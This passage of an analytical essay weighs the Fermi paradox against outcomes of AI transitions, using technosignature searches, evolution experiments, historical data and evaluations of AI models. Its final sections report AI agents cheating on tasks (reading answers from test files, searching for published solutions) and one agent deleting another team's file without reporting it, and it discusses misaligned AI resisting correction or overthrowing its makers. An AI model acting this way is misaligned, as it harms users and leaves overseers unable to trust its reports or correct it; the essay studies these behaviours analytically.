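A civilization confined to one planet would give off too little heat for these surveys to detect, but it might transmit radio signals. Radio astronomers have mostly looked for signals that span a narrower range of frequencies than any natural signal. Earth's transmissions increasingly spread their power over a wide range, so *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) looked for broadband emission instead. It used images of stars within about 330 light-years, taken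 from a survey that the Very Large Array, a radio telescope in New Mexico, has been conducting since 2017.

In the first set of images, 51 radio sources appeared to coincide with stars. Fifty of the stars were of types known to emit radio waves naturally, and the remaining source was probably a background galaxy, because later images showed it was not at the star's position. Croft then measured the radio brightness at each star's position in all the images. Because many stars flare, a faint detection could count as a possible transmitter only if it was at the position of one of some 33,000 quieter stars. One of those stars showed steady emission, but chance alone would produce 1.3 such detections on average.

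Around a typical star, this survey could detect leakage only above 400 million watts per hertz. Earth leaks about 400 watts per hertz in total, so a copy of Earth would have to leak a million times as much to be detected there. Even around Barnard's Star, six light-years away, it would have to leak nearly 600 times as much. A civilization that used a thousand times as much power as we do, and leaked in proportion, would have gone undetected around every star in the sample except Barnard's Star.

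Deliberate beams carry only a little further. The planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico looked like a transmitter of 20 trillion watts to anyone in its path. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes a search that could have detected very narrowband signals from a similar radar only out to about 10 or 13 light-years. Inside the solar system, astronomers can detect far weaker transmitters. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) reports about four hours of observations of the third known object to arrive from another star system. The astronomers could have detected a narrowband transmitter of three milliwatts, much weaker than a mobile phone, but they found none.

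Set against the four endings described at the start, the searches could have found the following:

| Ending | Infrared surveys of galaxies | Radio searches of nearby stars |
|---|---|---|
| Makers in control and expanding | Yes, if they use roughly 5–20% of a galaxy's starlight | Only very powerful transmitters |
| Misaligned AI expanding | The same | The same |
| Destruction of both | No | No |
| Lasting confinement to one planet | No | Only transmitters far stronger than Earth's |

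Searches that find nothing are evidence against large-scale expansion. They provide almost no evidence about how many civilizations died out and how many survived without expanding.

### The visibility objection

Many people fear misaligned AI because it would gather resources for goals its makers never intended, and other stars are a very large resource. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that expanding unfriendly AI (UFAI) therefore cannot be the "Great Filter", the main reason the sky is empty. If many civilizations had reached our stage and their own AI had then overthrown most of them, AI would now be spreading from many planets, and we would see it or it would already have reached us. The post adds that anyone confident that the filter is still ahead of us should worry less about expanding AI, and that anyone who considers such AI the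 main danger should think the filter is probably behind us.

Armstrong put the argument more briefly in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014). AI could easily colonize the universe, so the filter must act before a civilization builds it. If AI is easy to build, humans are already close to building it, which leaves little room for a filter between our stage and AI, so the filter is early. A reader suggested that civilizations might instead die out just before they build AI. Another replied that civilizations would develop technologies in different orders, so a disaster could always strike just before AI only if it came from a technology that directly preceded superintelligence everywhere.

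The objection works against expanding AI as an explanation of silence but, as noted earlier, leaves open how often makers lose control. Suppose n other civilizations reached our stage long enough ago for us to have seen them expand. Let a be the chance that such a civilization expands with its AI under control (aligned), m the chance that a misaligned AI expands in its place, and v the chance that we would have noticed either one. The expected number of detections is then

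n × v × (a + m)

If we find none, the same rule we used for the galaxies implies that a + m is probably no more than 3/(nv). If n is 10,000 and we would notice every expansion, a + m is at most about 0.03%. This limits the sum of a and m but not their ratio, so someone who thought a and m equally likely beforehand has no reason to change their mind.

This result depends on both kinds of expansion being equally visible. Suppose that one other civilization built AI near us long ago, and that makers who keep control always expand. On one theory makers keep control 90% of the time, and on another only 10%. If misaligned AI also always expands, silence is impossible on both theories, so it favors neither. But if misaligned AI never expands, silence has a probability of 10% on the first theory and 90% on the second, which makes it strong evidence that makers usually lose control. The visibility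 objection therefore depends on whether a misaligned AI would be quiet.

### Why an AI might stay quiet

Readers of Armstrong's post discussed one way this could happen. Builders who cared about safety would probably give their early systems goals that concerned only their own planet, and weapons designers might do the same for efficiency. Another reader objected that energy is useful for almost any goal, and that most of it lies outside the home system. The reply was that energy from another star would arrive far too late to help a fast-thinking AI with its work at home. Someone else imagined an AI that destroyed all life on its planet to end suffering, but such an AI would have a reason to do the same elsewhere.

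Local goals could plausibly keep some misaligned AIs at home. But to explain the silence of many civilizations, local goals would have to keep nearly all misaligned AIs at home for as long as they lasted, a kind of uniformity that Hart found implausible. Even an AI that cared only about one planet might send out probes to watch for rivals.

A misaligned AI could also fail to outlive its makers, as Garrett's forecast requires, if it killed them before it could run mines, factories and power stations without them. This would require an AI strong enough to destroy a civilization but too weak to replace its workers. AI might pass through such a stage on many planets, but there is no obvious reason for disaster to nearly always strike then.

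Sergey Popov proposed in a 2026 article that AI would make civilizations less inclined to expand, according to Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026). He argued that civilizations hand more decisions to AI as they grow too complex for their members to manage, and that a rational AI would advise against settling the galaxy if people mainly wanted to do it for prestige or romance.

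Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on a civilization's goals, and that backups serve many goals. He argues that sending backups elsewhere is worthwhile if pV is greater than c, where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would end a civilization living in one place, V is the value it puts on its survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of sending the backups. This comparison is crude because it assumes that the backups would work, but c would be very small. A ten-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light carries about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer of collectors near Earth in nine hours. By launching one probe a year, a civilization could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years in 10,000 years.

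Ivliev expects such expansion to be quiet. The probes would be small, hibernate for long periods and rarely transmit, so infrared surveys of galaxies could not detect them. But he does not think this explains why we have found no sign of aliens. Even at 1% of the speed of light, probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, so a single old civilization could have put one in our solar system. He concludes that probably no old civilization within reach ever used AI to run industry in space. That is a reasonable guess, but astronomers have done little searching for small, inactive objects on the Moon, among the asteroids or in stable orbits.

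Popov's and Ivliev's arguments apply to aligned and misaligned AI alike. If both kinds expand quietly, v is smaller and silence limits a + m less tightly, but it still doesn't constrain the ratio of a to m. Misaligned AI would have to be quieter than aligned AI for silence to favor theories on which makers usually lose control, and neither argument gives a reason to expect that it is.

### When two dangers exclude each other

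If misaligned AI would expand visibly, an AI takeover cannot be the late filter, the disaster that stops nearly every civilization at our stage. Strong evidence for either a late filter or hostile AI is then evidence against the other. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, calls such risks anti-correlated and argues that humanity should possibly be more optimistic if it has convincing evidence of both dangers than of only one.

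An invented example shows how this counterintuitive claim could be true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we face a late filter, a 10% chance that we face hostile AI, and an 80% chance that we face neither. There is a 90% chance that our detection methods are sound, in which case they give each warning exactly when that danger is real. Otherwise, each warning independently has a 50% chance of appearing. If we get only the late-filter warning, the chance that we face one of the dangers rises from 20% to 83%. If we get both warnings, our methods must be unsound, because the two dangers cannot both be real. The warnings then tell us nothing, and the chance returns to 20%.

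The conclusion changes if errors in the two kinds of evidence are independent. Suppose each warning appears 90% of the time when its danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not. A warning of a late filter alone then puts the chance of danger at 53%, and both warnings together put it at 69%. Independent errors seem more likely than a shared one, because evidence about a late filter comes mostly from astronomy and biology, while evidence about hostile AI comes mostly from AI research. The two risks are also anti-correlated only if hostile AI would be visible. An AI that killed its makers and never spread into space could itself be the late filter, in which case both warnings could be correct.

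### Expansion leaves no room for later observers

The searches may also be a poor guide to how often civilizations expand, even with better telescopes, because astronomers can evolve only in places that no other civilization has already taken over.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) built a model around this selection effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They assume that evolution has to complete n hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time T rises in proportion to Tⁿ. Their middle estimate of n, based on the timing of events on Earth, is 6, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization. Some small stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If their planets stay habitable for most of that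 time, nearly all civilizations should arise in the distant future, and humans have appeared surprisingly early.

The model explains this with a deadline set by civilizations that become "loud", meaning they spread at a common high speed, visibly change the space they occupy and keep it. No independent civilization can arise in that space afterwards, so any that evolves under an empty sky must be early. Hanson and colleagues fitted the model to the evidence and estimated that loud civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

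It may seem impossible for so much expansion to go unnoticed, but we could easily miss it if it is fast. Suppose an expansion begins a billion light-years away. Its light reaches us after a billion years, and the settlers arrive some time later. Only in between could anyone here see them coming (the figures ignore the expansion of the universe):

| Speed of settlers, as a share of light speed | Settlers arrive after | Time during which we could see them |
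|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 billion years | 9 billion years |
| 50% | 2 billion years | 1 billion years |
| 90% | 1.11 billion years | 110 million years |
| 99% | 1.01 billion years | 10 million years |

If loud civilizations expand fast, most places see an empty sky until almost the time they are occupied. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* finds that expansion speeds below about a third of light speed are hard to reconcile with the fact that we see no such civilizations. They could be slower if they changed their surroundings only subtly, and astronomers might then find their borders as long circular arcs across the sky.

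A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* had already suggested that AI might expand at nearly the speed of light, in which case every civilization could survive its AI transition and we would still see nothing. Another reader objected that if civilizations were common, they would have filled the galaxy long ago, and most of those that saw empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do. Hanson and colleagues' model avoids this problem because it makes loud civilizations very rare, about one per million galaxies. The model weakens the visibility objection at the largest scales, where misaligned AI could already have taken over much of the universe without our knowing. The objection still applies to our own galaxy and its neighbors.

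This kind of selection would also distort any record of our predecessors. Suppose 1,000 separate regions each produce one civilization, and half of these civilizations expand to fill their regions. A second civilization can then arise only in the other 500 regions. Its astronomers will find that their only predecessor failed to expand, so the failure rate will appear to be 100% when it is really 50%. If we discovered the ruins of a dead civilization nearby, we would need to correct for this effect before using them to estimate how often civilizations fail.

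The earlier worked example, which had either one civilization or a sequence of 101, allowed later civilizations to arise and see an expansion in progress. If expansion instead prevents later civilizations from arising, every civilization that exists sees a silent sky. Self-sampling then gives us a 57% chance of success whether the reference class is all civilizations or only those that see silence, and self-indication still gives 24%.

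### What the remaining sample represents

Hanson and colleagues use humanity's date as a sample of when loud civilizations begin, even though we may never become one. They compare this to standing on a strange planet, judging from how things move that you could jump 1.3 meters, and estimating the planet's gravity from that without jumping. The comparison is fair if our place and time are typical of those where loud civilizations begin, an assumption that is a form of the mediocrity principle.

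The model also connects the silence of our galaxy to our own prospects by giving each civilization a 1 in R chance of becoming loud. At n = 6, R has to be more than 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in the Milky Way. So someone who believes that our galaxy has had several civilizations like ours should conclude that hardly any become loud, while someone who gives humanity a good chance of becoming loud should conclude that we are probably the first here. When one of the paper's authors asked on Twitter, the median answer for humanity was an R of about 2.5, or a 40% chance.

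R is the same for every civilization in this model, and Tristan Cook's extension also gives them all the same chance of expanding. Both models therefore assume that civilizations are exchangeable and cannot test whether they are. Chances that varied between civilizations but had the same average would produce the same pattern of loud civilizations. The models also do not distinguish expansion by the makers of AI from expansion by misaligned AI.

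The civilizations that can observe an empty sky are those that reach our stage before anyone else reaches them. They have not yet gone through their AI transitions, so they include both future successes and future failures. Compared with all the civilizations that would have arisen if nobody expanded, they are more likely to be early and to have had neighbors that failed or never existed. Nobody knows whether early civilizations are better or worse at controlling AI. The sample also contains no record of how transitions end, because fast expansion leaves no later observers, and if a transition ended quietly, we could not distinguish that planet by telescope from one where no civilization ever arose.

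## Evidence from evolution and human history on which outcomes repeat

We cannot observe how other AI transitions ended, or rerun ours to see whether it would end the same way. However, some processes in biology and human history have happened many times. In bacteria, animals and human societies, broad functional results recur much more often than the details behind them. But some broad results have appeared only once, and every case comes from Earth.

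### Gould and Conway Morris

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and replaying it from an early point. He expected different life forms every time, and doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". Natural selection would still operate, but only on the mutations that happened to arise, and a trivial early difference could change what was able to evolve later.

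The British paleontologist Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* recounts his comparison of evolution to a drop of water that runs downhill along an easy path and inevitably reaches the ocean. In his view, environments pose a limited number of problems and physics allows a limited number of good solutions, so unrelated lineages keep arriving at the same ones, which biologists call convergent evolution. His paper *Evolution* (2010) mentions that bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved rotary motors for swimming. It adds that convergences among microbes adapted to extreme heat and salt may make microbial life on other planets unexpectedly predictable.

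Collecting examples cannot settle the dispute. Saber teeth evolved at least five times, but *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that we rarely know how many other lineages faced the same conditions and failed to evolve such a trait. The paper also lists kinds of animal that evolved only once, including elephants, octopuses, chameleons and hominins, the group that contains humans. If the first species to build a civilization keeps others from following, as Riché argued, we could expect to find only one such species per planet. The paper uses New Zealand as evidence against the view that life on Earth-like planets would look like ours. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and its wildlife came to include flightless parrots, flightless wrens, giant eagles and a bat that lives partly on the ground.

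Part of the disagreement is about how finely to describe an outcome. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, and the woodpecker both find grubs inside dead wood and pull them out. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, flexible finger. This counts as convergence if the outcome is described as an animal that eats grubs from wood, but not if it is described as an animal with a beak like a chisel.

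Gould also used "contingency" in two senses, which the philosopher John Beatty separated. In one, identical starting points can lead to different results by chance. In the other, the result depends on what happened earlier. If AI transitions are contingent in the first sense, even a perfect copy of Earth might end its transition differently from us. If they are contingent only in the second, the copy would end as we do, and other civilizations would differ from us because their histories differ. Gould thought nobody could run the experiment that would tell these apart, but biologists have since run it on a small scale.

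### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain, all in the same broth. Every day, apart from some interruptions, researchers move a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where the population regrows. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample of each, which they can revive later. Barrick (2025), whose Texas laboratory maintained the experiment for 7,000 generations, reports that it resumed in Michigan in September 2025 at generation 82,000.

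The populations began identical and live under identical conditions, so chance must be the source of any differences between them. They are also about as exchangeable as separate histories can be, which makes them a good place to try the Laplace formula from the earlier worked example, (k + 1)/(n + 2). The last column applies it to an imaginary thirteenth flask. The count for coexisting lineages comes from N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, and the others from Blount's review:

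| What evolved | Populations, out of 12 | Forecast for a thirteenth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth and larger cells | 12 | 93% |
| Separate lineages that coexist | 9 | 71% |
| A much higher mutation rate | 6 | 50% |
| Growth on citrate in the presence of oxygen | 1 | 14% |

All four are broad descriptions of what the bacteria do, yet one outcome is universal and another nearly unique. An even split, like the one for mutation rates, is as unpredictable as a yes-or-no outcome can be. So chance alone can produce large differences, as Gould's first sense of contingency requires. But in every row, even where the outcome is contingent, the twelve flasks are still the best guide to what a thirteenth would do.

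The populations differ more in their details. They often gained helpful mutations in the same genes, but rarely the same change to the DNA sequence. Most now grow about equally well on glucose, the sugar in their broth, but their growth on other foods varies considerably. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) describes a similar pattern across animals, plants and yeasts, in which individual mutations are unpredictable but some higher-level results are more predictable over long periods. *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment* (Bons, Chabas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that followed four populations of a virus for 412 generations. The populations ended up with largely different mixtures of genotypes, but several changes happened in parallel.

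### How one population came to use citrate

The broth in Lenski's experiment contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. According to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018), the recipe dates from 1950, when its inventors added citrate to make penicillin more deadly to bacteria, and later laboratories copied it. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so for 15 years every flask held a large supply of food that none of the bacteria could use.

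After about 31,500 generations, a cell in one population acquired a mutation that let it use a little of the citrate. By generation 33,000 its descendants were using all of it, and the population had grown several times larger. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by August 2024, when the experiment reached 80,000 generations.

The change may have needed only a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time. Or this population might have picked up earlier mutations that made the change possible. To find out, researchers revived samples from many points in the population's past and reran its evolution thousands of times. If a single rare mutation were enough, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to evolve citrate use. Blount and colleagues report that it evolved again only in samples from generation 20,000 or later.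 This is contingency in Gould's second sense, since something in the population's earlier history had changed its chances of evolving citrate use.

Leon and colleagues investigated what that was by inserting the first citrate mutation into bacteria from different periods. In the original ancestor it gave an advantage of about 1%, near the limit of what they could measure. Early on, other mutations improved growth on glucose so much that any citrate users would have lost the competition. Some of those improvements then made citrate use harmful. The citrate mutation was a disadvantage in 11 of 23 later strains from the same population, and in five of those 11 it reduced fitness by more than 20%. Further mutations eventually restored a small benefit of around 2%. By then competition had slowed enough for weak citrate users to survive until they acquired the mutations that made the ability very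 useful.

By generation 20,000, the twelve flasks were no longer exchangeable to someone who knew all this. But nobody knew it at the time, and inspecting the bacteria would not have revealed which flask would be the exception. Researchers learned which differences mattered, and in which direction, by rerunning the flasks' history. A forecaster can't rerun human history to find out whether some human peculiarity makes an AI disaster more or less likely.

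Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that history played this role. When they gave another strain of *E. coli* citrate as its only food, it evolved the ability to eat it independently several times, within 12 to 100 generations. It also did so with glucose present when they moved the bacteria to new broth weekly instead of daily, which left them longer with only citrate to eat. Lenski's strain has a defective gene that theirs does not, so it needed an extra mutation to use citrate fully. They put the chance of getting both necessary changes at about one in 10¹⁴ and estimate that about that many cells had lived by the time Lenski's strain got them, so they see no need for a special history.

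Their calculation doesn't explain why late samples could repeat the change and early ones could not. Their other explanation, the defective gene, is itself an accident of the strain's past. Minnich and Hovde think that if Lenski had chosen their strain, all twelve flasks would probably have evolved citrate use quickly, which makes the outcome depend on a decision taken in 1988. Their experiments are more persuasive on another point. The same ability that appeared in one flask out of twelve under weak, intermittent pressure appeared repeatedly within weeks when the bacteria had a strong and lasting need for it. Whether an outcome is convergent may therefore depend on how strongly circumstances favor it. (Because the strains were different too, the comparison does not isolate the effect of pressure.)

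### Different starting points

Alien civilizations would not start out identical, so experiments that begin with different organisms are closer to the case of AI. In one, researchers took a strain from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and gave them a different sugar, maltose. Their growth on maltose varied greatly at first, because they had not been selected for it. After 1,000 generations on maltose, most of this variation had disappeared, as selection for growth on that sugar largely overrode the effects of their separate histories.

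Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species. Their conclusions about when outcomes repeat can be put as four conditions, each a matter of degree:

- the populations are closely related, or have not been apart for long;
- they face the same conditions, preferably simple ones;
- few alternative solutions exist, or the alternatives work about equally well;
- the description of the outcome is broad, such as "grows faster" as opposed to "has this mutation".

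The third condition is easier to understand using biologists' picture of a landscape, where each point is a possible set of genes and its height represents how well the organism does. Selection tends to push a population uphill. If there is only one hill, every population ends up at the top, wherever it started. If there are many, a population can get stuck at the top of a low one, so its starting point matters a great deal. Blount and colleagues warn that this explanation can become circular, because biologists mostly infer the shape of a landscape from the outcomes they are trying to explain.

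Later events can also matter more than an early lead. In another of Lenski's populations, the lineage that eventually took over was at first less fit than a rival that died out. Reruns showed that it won because it was more likely to produce large improvements later.

N'Guessan and colleagues compared organisms that are much less alike. They grew ten populations of fission yeast for 10,000 generations under the same conditions as an earlier experiment on budding yeast, the species used in bread and beer. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes, but they separated long ago and deal with oxygen and sugar differently. Every population of fission yeast became fitter, and the ten often changed in similar ways. But the genes involved were mostly different from those in budding yeast, and the gains were smaller. The most common change, which made the yeast less dependent on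 oxygen, had not appeared in the budding yeast experiments, although it had evolved in wild relatives of fission yeast.

If we loosely compare training an AI to selection, this result suggests that different species' AIs could all become more capable while working quite differently inside. It also suggests that results from one species' attempts are better evidence about its other attempts than about another species' attempts. But two yeasts still share an ancestor, most of their genes and a test tube, and two civilizations from separate origins of life would share none of these.

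### Farming, states and writing

Human societies have also gone through similar changes separately. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* recounts how people in about a dozen regions independently domesticated plants and animals and settled in villages, and how similar towns and cities followed in many parts of the Old and New Worlds. People in these regions did not copy farming or village life from one another, but these beginnings were not independent of the climate, because all of them came after it had stabilized at the end of the last Ice Age. The groups also belonged to the same species and were responding to much the same opportunity.

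*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) is the most systematic attempt to measure how alike the resulting societies were. The team used the work of historians and archaeologists to build a database called Seshat, which covered 414 polities, from independent villages to empires, in 30 areas across ten regions of the world. For each century from the start of farming until just before industrialization, they recorded up to 51 variables, including population, the number of administrative levels, and whether there were judges, roads, written records or coins. They combined these variables into nine characteristics.

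All nine characteristics tended to rise and fall together. A single scale, which Turchin and colleagues call social complexity, captured 77% of the variation among them. Someone who knows that a society had a large population and territory can therefore guess fairly well whether it had officials, records and money, though the 77% doesn't measure how predictable history is.

To check that this held across continents, the team left out one region at a time and predicted it with a model fitted to the rest of the world. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America, 0.70 for East Asia and 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The poor results were mostly in regions with few societies to predict. About 18% of the data was missing, and the team filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They report that the main result held under many changes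 to their assumptions.

The pattern has practical causes. A ruler can supervise a small territory in person, but full-time officials tend to appear once a state extends more than about a day's round trip from its capital. Similar problems produced similar solutions, much as Conway Morris would expect. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, used a revised version of the same data to sort 271 societies and found two broad types containing five smaller groups. However, much of the quantitative evidence comes from one source, Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which use it.

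Turchin and colleagues studied how societies are built, not how they end, which is the main limitation of their work for forecasting AI transitions. Their records show frequent declines in complexity, some of them dramatic, but the researchers leave the causes to future research. Two empires with the same population, bureaucracy and coinage could still have ended quite differently.

Inventions also repeat. People invented writing separately in western Eurasia, east Asia and Mesoamerica, so it did not depend on the peculiarities of one culture. Within a single culture, two people often make the same discovery at nearly the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus in the 17th century, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each discovered natural selection in the 19th. These cases show that the discoveries did not depend on one genius, but they are weak evidence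 that another civilization would make them, because Darwin and Wallace had grown up in the same country and had both read Thomas Malthus on population.

The number of independent cases also falls as the achievements get closer to AI. Farming began about a dozen times and writing at least three times, but industrialization began once and then spread. Because its spread left no society isolated enough to industrialize independently, the single case doesn't show that industrialization is unlikely in a farming society. A fast-expanding civilization would similarly prevent later ones from arising in the space it occupies.

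### Burke's objection

In *Teleology and the Fermi Paradox*, the historian Timothy Burke (2013) thinks most discussions of the Fermi paradox treat one reading of Western history as if it were a law. In this reading, intelligence and tools lead to farming and settlement, then large states, then advanced technology, and finally something like the modern world and its imagined future in space. "Teleology" is the belief that a process is heading towards a particular end. Biologists long ago stopped thinking that evolution is heading towards humans, but Burke finds that many scientists still think this way about intelligence and technology.

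Burke gives several reasons for doubt. People have been very bad at predicting technology even on Earth. In the late 19th century they expected travel to keep getting faster and cheaper, in the mid-20th they expected to live in space, and almost nobody foresaw the personal computer or the internet. Even the wheel may not be inevitable. An intelligent species that lived underwater, or that could signal over many miles, might need different technologies from ours. Burke suggests thinking of filling the galaxy with self-copying probes as a gigantic art project, no more inevitable than the pyramids. Another species might never think of it, or might find it pointless.

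A reader replied that Burke was treating the decision to send probes as if it were a bodily trait, fixed for a whole species throughout its existence. The reader thought it was more like wearing hats or building pyramids, which some members of a species might do at some time. This repeats Hart's argument about uniformity, which works less well for the steps that make such a project possible. A Sumerian merchant who wanted to launch a probe could not have done so, because it required inventions that other people made over thousands of years.

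The human record only partly supports Burke. The early steps he lists, from farming to cities and states, did recur in separate places, so the sequence is not just Europeans' account of their own history. But all of these cases involved humans, and there is only one case of the later steps. His objection is also mainly about how many civilizations build AI. If the route to AI depends on accidents of human biology and history, few others will have taken it, but that wouldn't tell us what usually happens to those that do.

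### Capability and control

None of this research is about AI, so it applies to AI transitions only by analogy. The analogy is closest for capability. The bacteria all evolved faster growth because it was an advantage every day in every flask and could be achieved in many ways. Nearly any species that builds AI will presumably want it to work better, and can keep whatever changes improve it. Rising capability is therefore a good candidate for a convergent outcome among civilizations that start building AI, even if their methods have little in common.

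Makers losing control of their AI may or may not be an outcome that repeats. Like faster growth, it is a broad outcome that could come about in many ways. If almost any goal gave a capable AI a reason to gather resources and resist correction, differences in design might matter as little as differences in mutations did for growth on glucose. But that claim needs evidence from AI, because the experiments can only illustrate how strong, constant pressure would lead different histories to similar outcomes.

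The same flasks provide an analogy for the opposite view. Populations that had become equally good at living on glucose differed considerably in how well they grew on foods they had not evolved with. An AI's makers can train and test it only in situations they can arrange, and they cannot fully arrange one in which it already has the power to replace them. Two civilizations could therefore build equally capable AIs that test equally well but behave very differently once they have that power.

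Describing outcomes broadly also doesn't guarantee that they converge. If there are only two possible endings, each equally likely, two civilizations will have the same ending half the time by luck. A late filter needs far more agreement than that. If many civilizations had reached our stage, it would need a reliability that nothing in biology or history comes close to demonstrating. All twelve flasks evolved faster growth, but if each had only an 80% chance of doing so, all twelve would still do so 7% of the time.

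Blount and colleagues found that close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones, in nature and, more tentatively, in the laboratory. Alien builders of AI would be less closely related to us than any organisms biologists have compared are to each other, so outcomes probably repeat less often between civilizations than they have on Earth. Outcomes that depend mainly on physics or mathematics would be exceptions, because those are the same for everyone. Some features of learning may be among these exceptions, which researchers could test by checking whether AI models trained separately, with different designs and data, end up alike.

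## Evidence from AI systems built on Earth

Engineers have trained many AI models separately, so researchers can check which results recur across them. Models built by different teams represent pictures and words in somewhat similar ways, and nearly all the leading models sometimes cheat on the tasks people give them. How often they cheat varies greatly, even though one species built them all with similar methods.

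### How much cheating rates differ

In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on leading models. One of the tests is for "reward hacking", in which an AI agent gets credit for a task through a shortcut instead of doing what the user wanted. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

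Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
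| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The scores are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little. But errors of that size cannot explain a gap of 62 percentage points.

Knowing who built a model sometimes helps predict its score. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. But Google's models alone cover most of the range, so a forecaster who knew only that Google built a new model would still be very unsure of its score. The models also don't fall on a single scale from safe to unsafe. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material an agent reads.

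AI probably varies more between civilizations than on Earth. Companies here share most of their methods and much of their training data, while an alien species would have none of that data. The total variation among all AI systems is the average variation within a civilization plus the variation between civilizations' averages, so it is at least as large as the average variation within a civilization. Unless Earth's models are unusually varied for one planet, we should expect alien AI to differ from ours at least as much as our models differ from one another.

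However, even large differences between models don't have to make AI transitions end differently. If every civilization builds some careful models and some reckless ones, and the ending depends on the most reckless one in use, then every transition could end the same way.

### A fault that nearly every model shares

All 20 models in Gray Swan's test scored above zero, so each cheated at least occasionally. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a similar result from other researchers, who gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and some read the answer from the test's files. Excluding the cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

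*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates are much closer together than Gray Swan's, but they cover models from only two companies and a different kind of task.

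Such agreement is weaker evidence about alien AI than it would be if the models were independent, which they are not. If the correlation between any two models' tendencies to cheat were 0.5 (an invented figure), 20 models would provide about as much information about the average tendency as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or roughly two, independent models.

If greater capability explained why cheating is so common, cheating would be about as likely to be convergent as rising capability itself. But CyberScoop reports that AISI found more capable models no more likely to cheat, and that its researchers instead blame training and alignment techniques. That makes cheating look more contingent, though perhaps not very contingent. Any species that rewards an AI for a measurable result risks rewarding shortcuts that produce the measurement without the result, even if it trains AI quite differently from us.

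How much the differences in cheating rates matter depends on whether a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. The next table gives the chance that a model cheats at least once, if each task is independent:

| Cheating rate per task | In 10 tasks | In 100 tasks | In 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% | 99.97% |
| 8.0% | 57% | 99.98% | Nearly 100% |
| 62.8% | 99.995% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

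After 1,000 tasks, both the best and worst models are practically certain to have cheated at least once. Most cheating does little harm, and people can correct it when they notice it. If makers can keep correcting it, a low cheating rate leaves them far less to correct and could determine how a transition ends. But if one uncorrected failure by any system could end a civilization, a lower rate might only delay the disaster.

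### Changing one thing at a time

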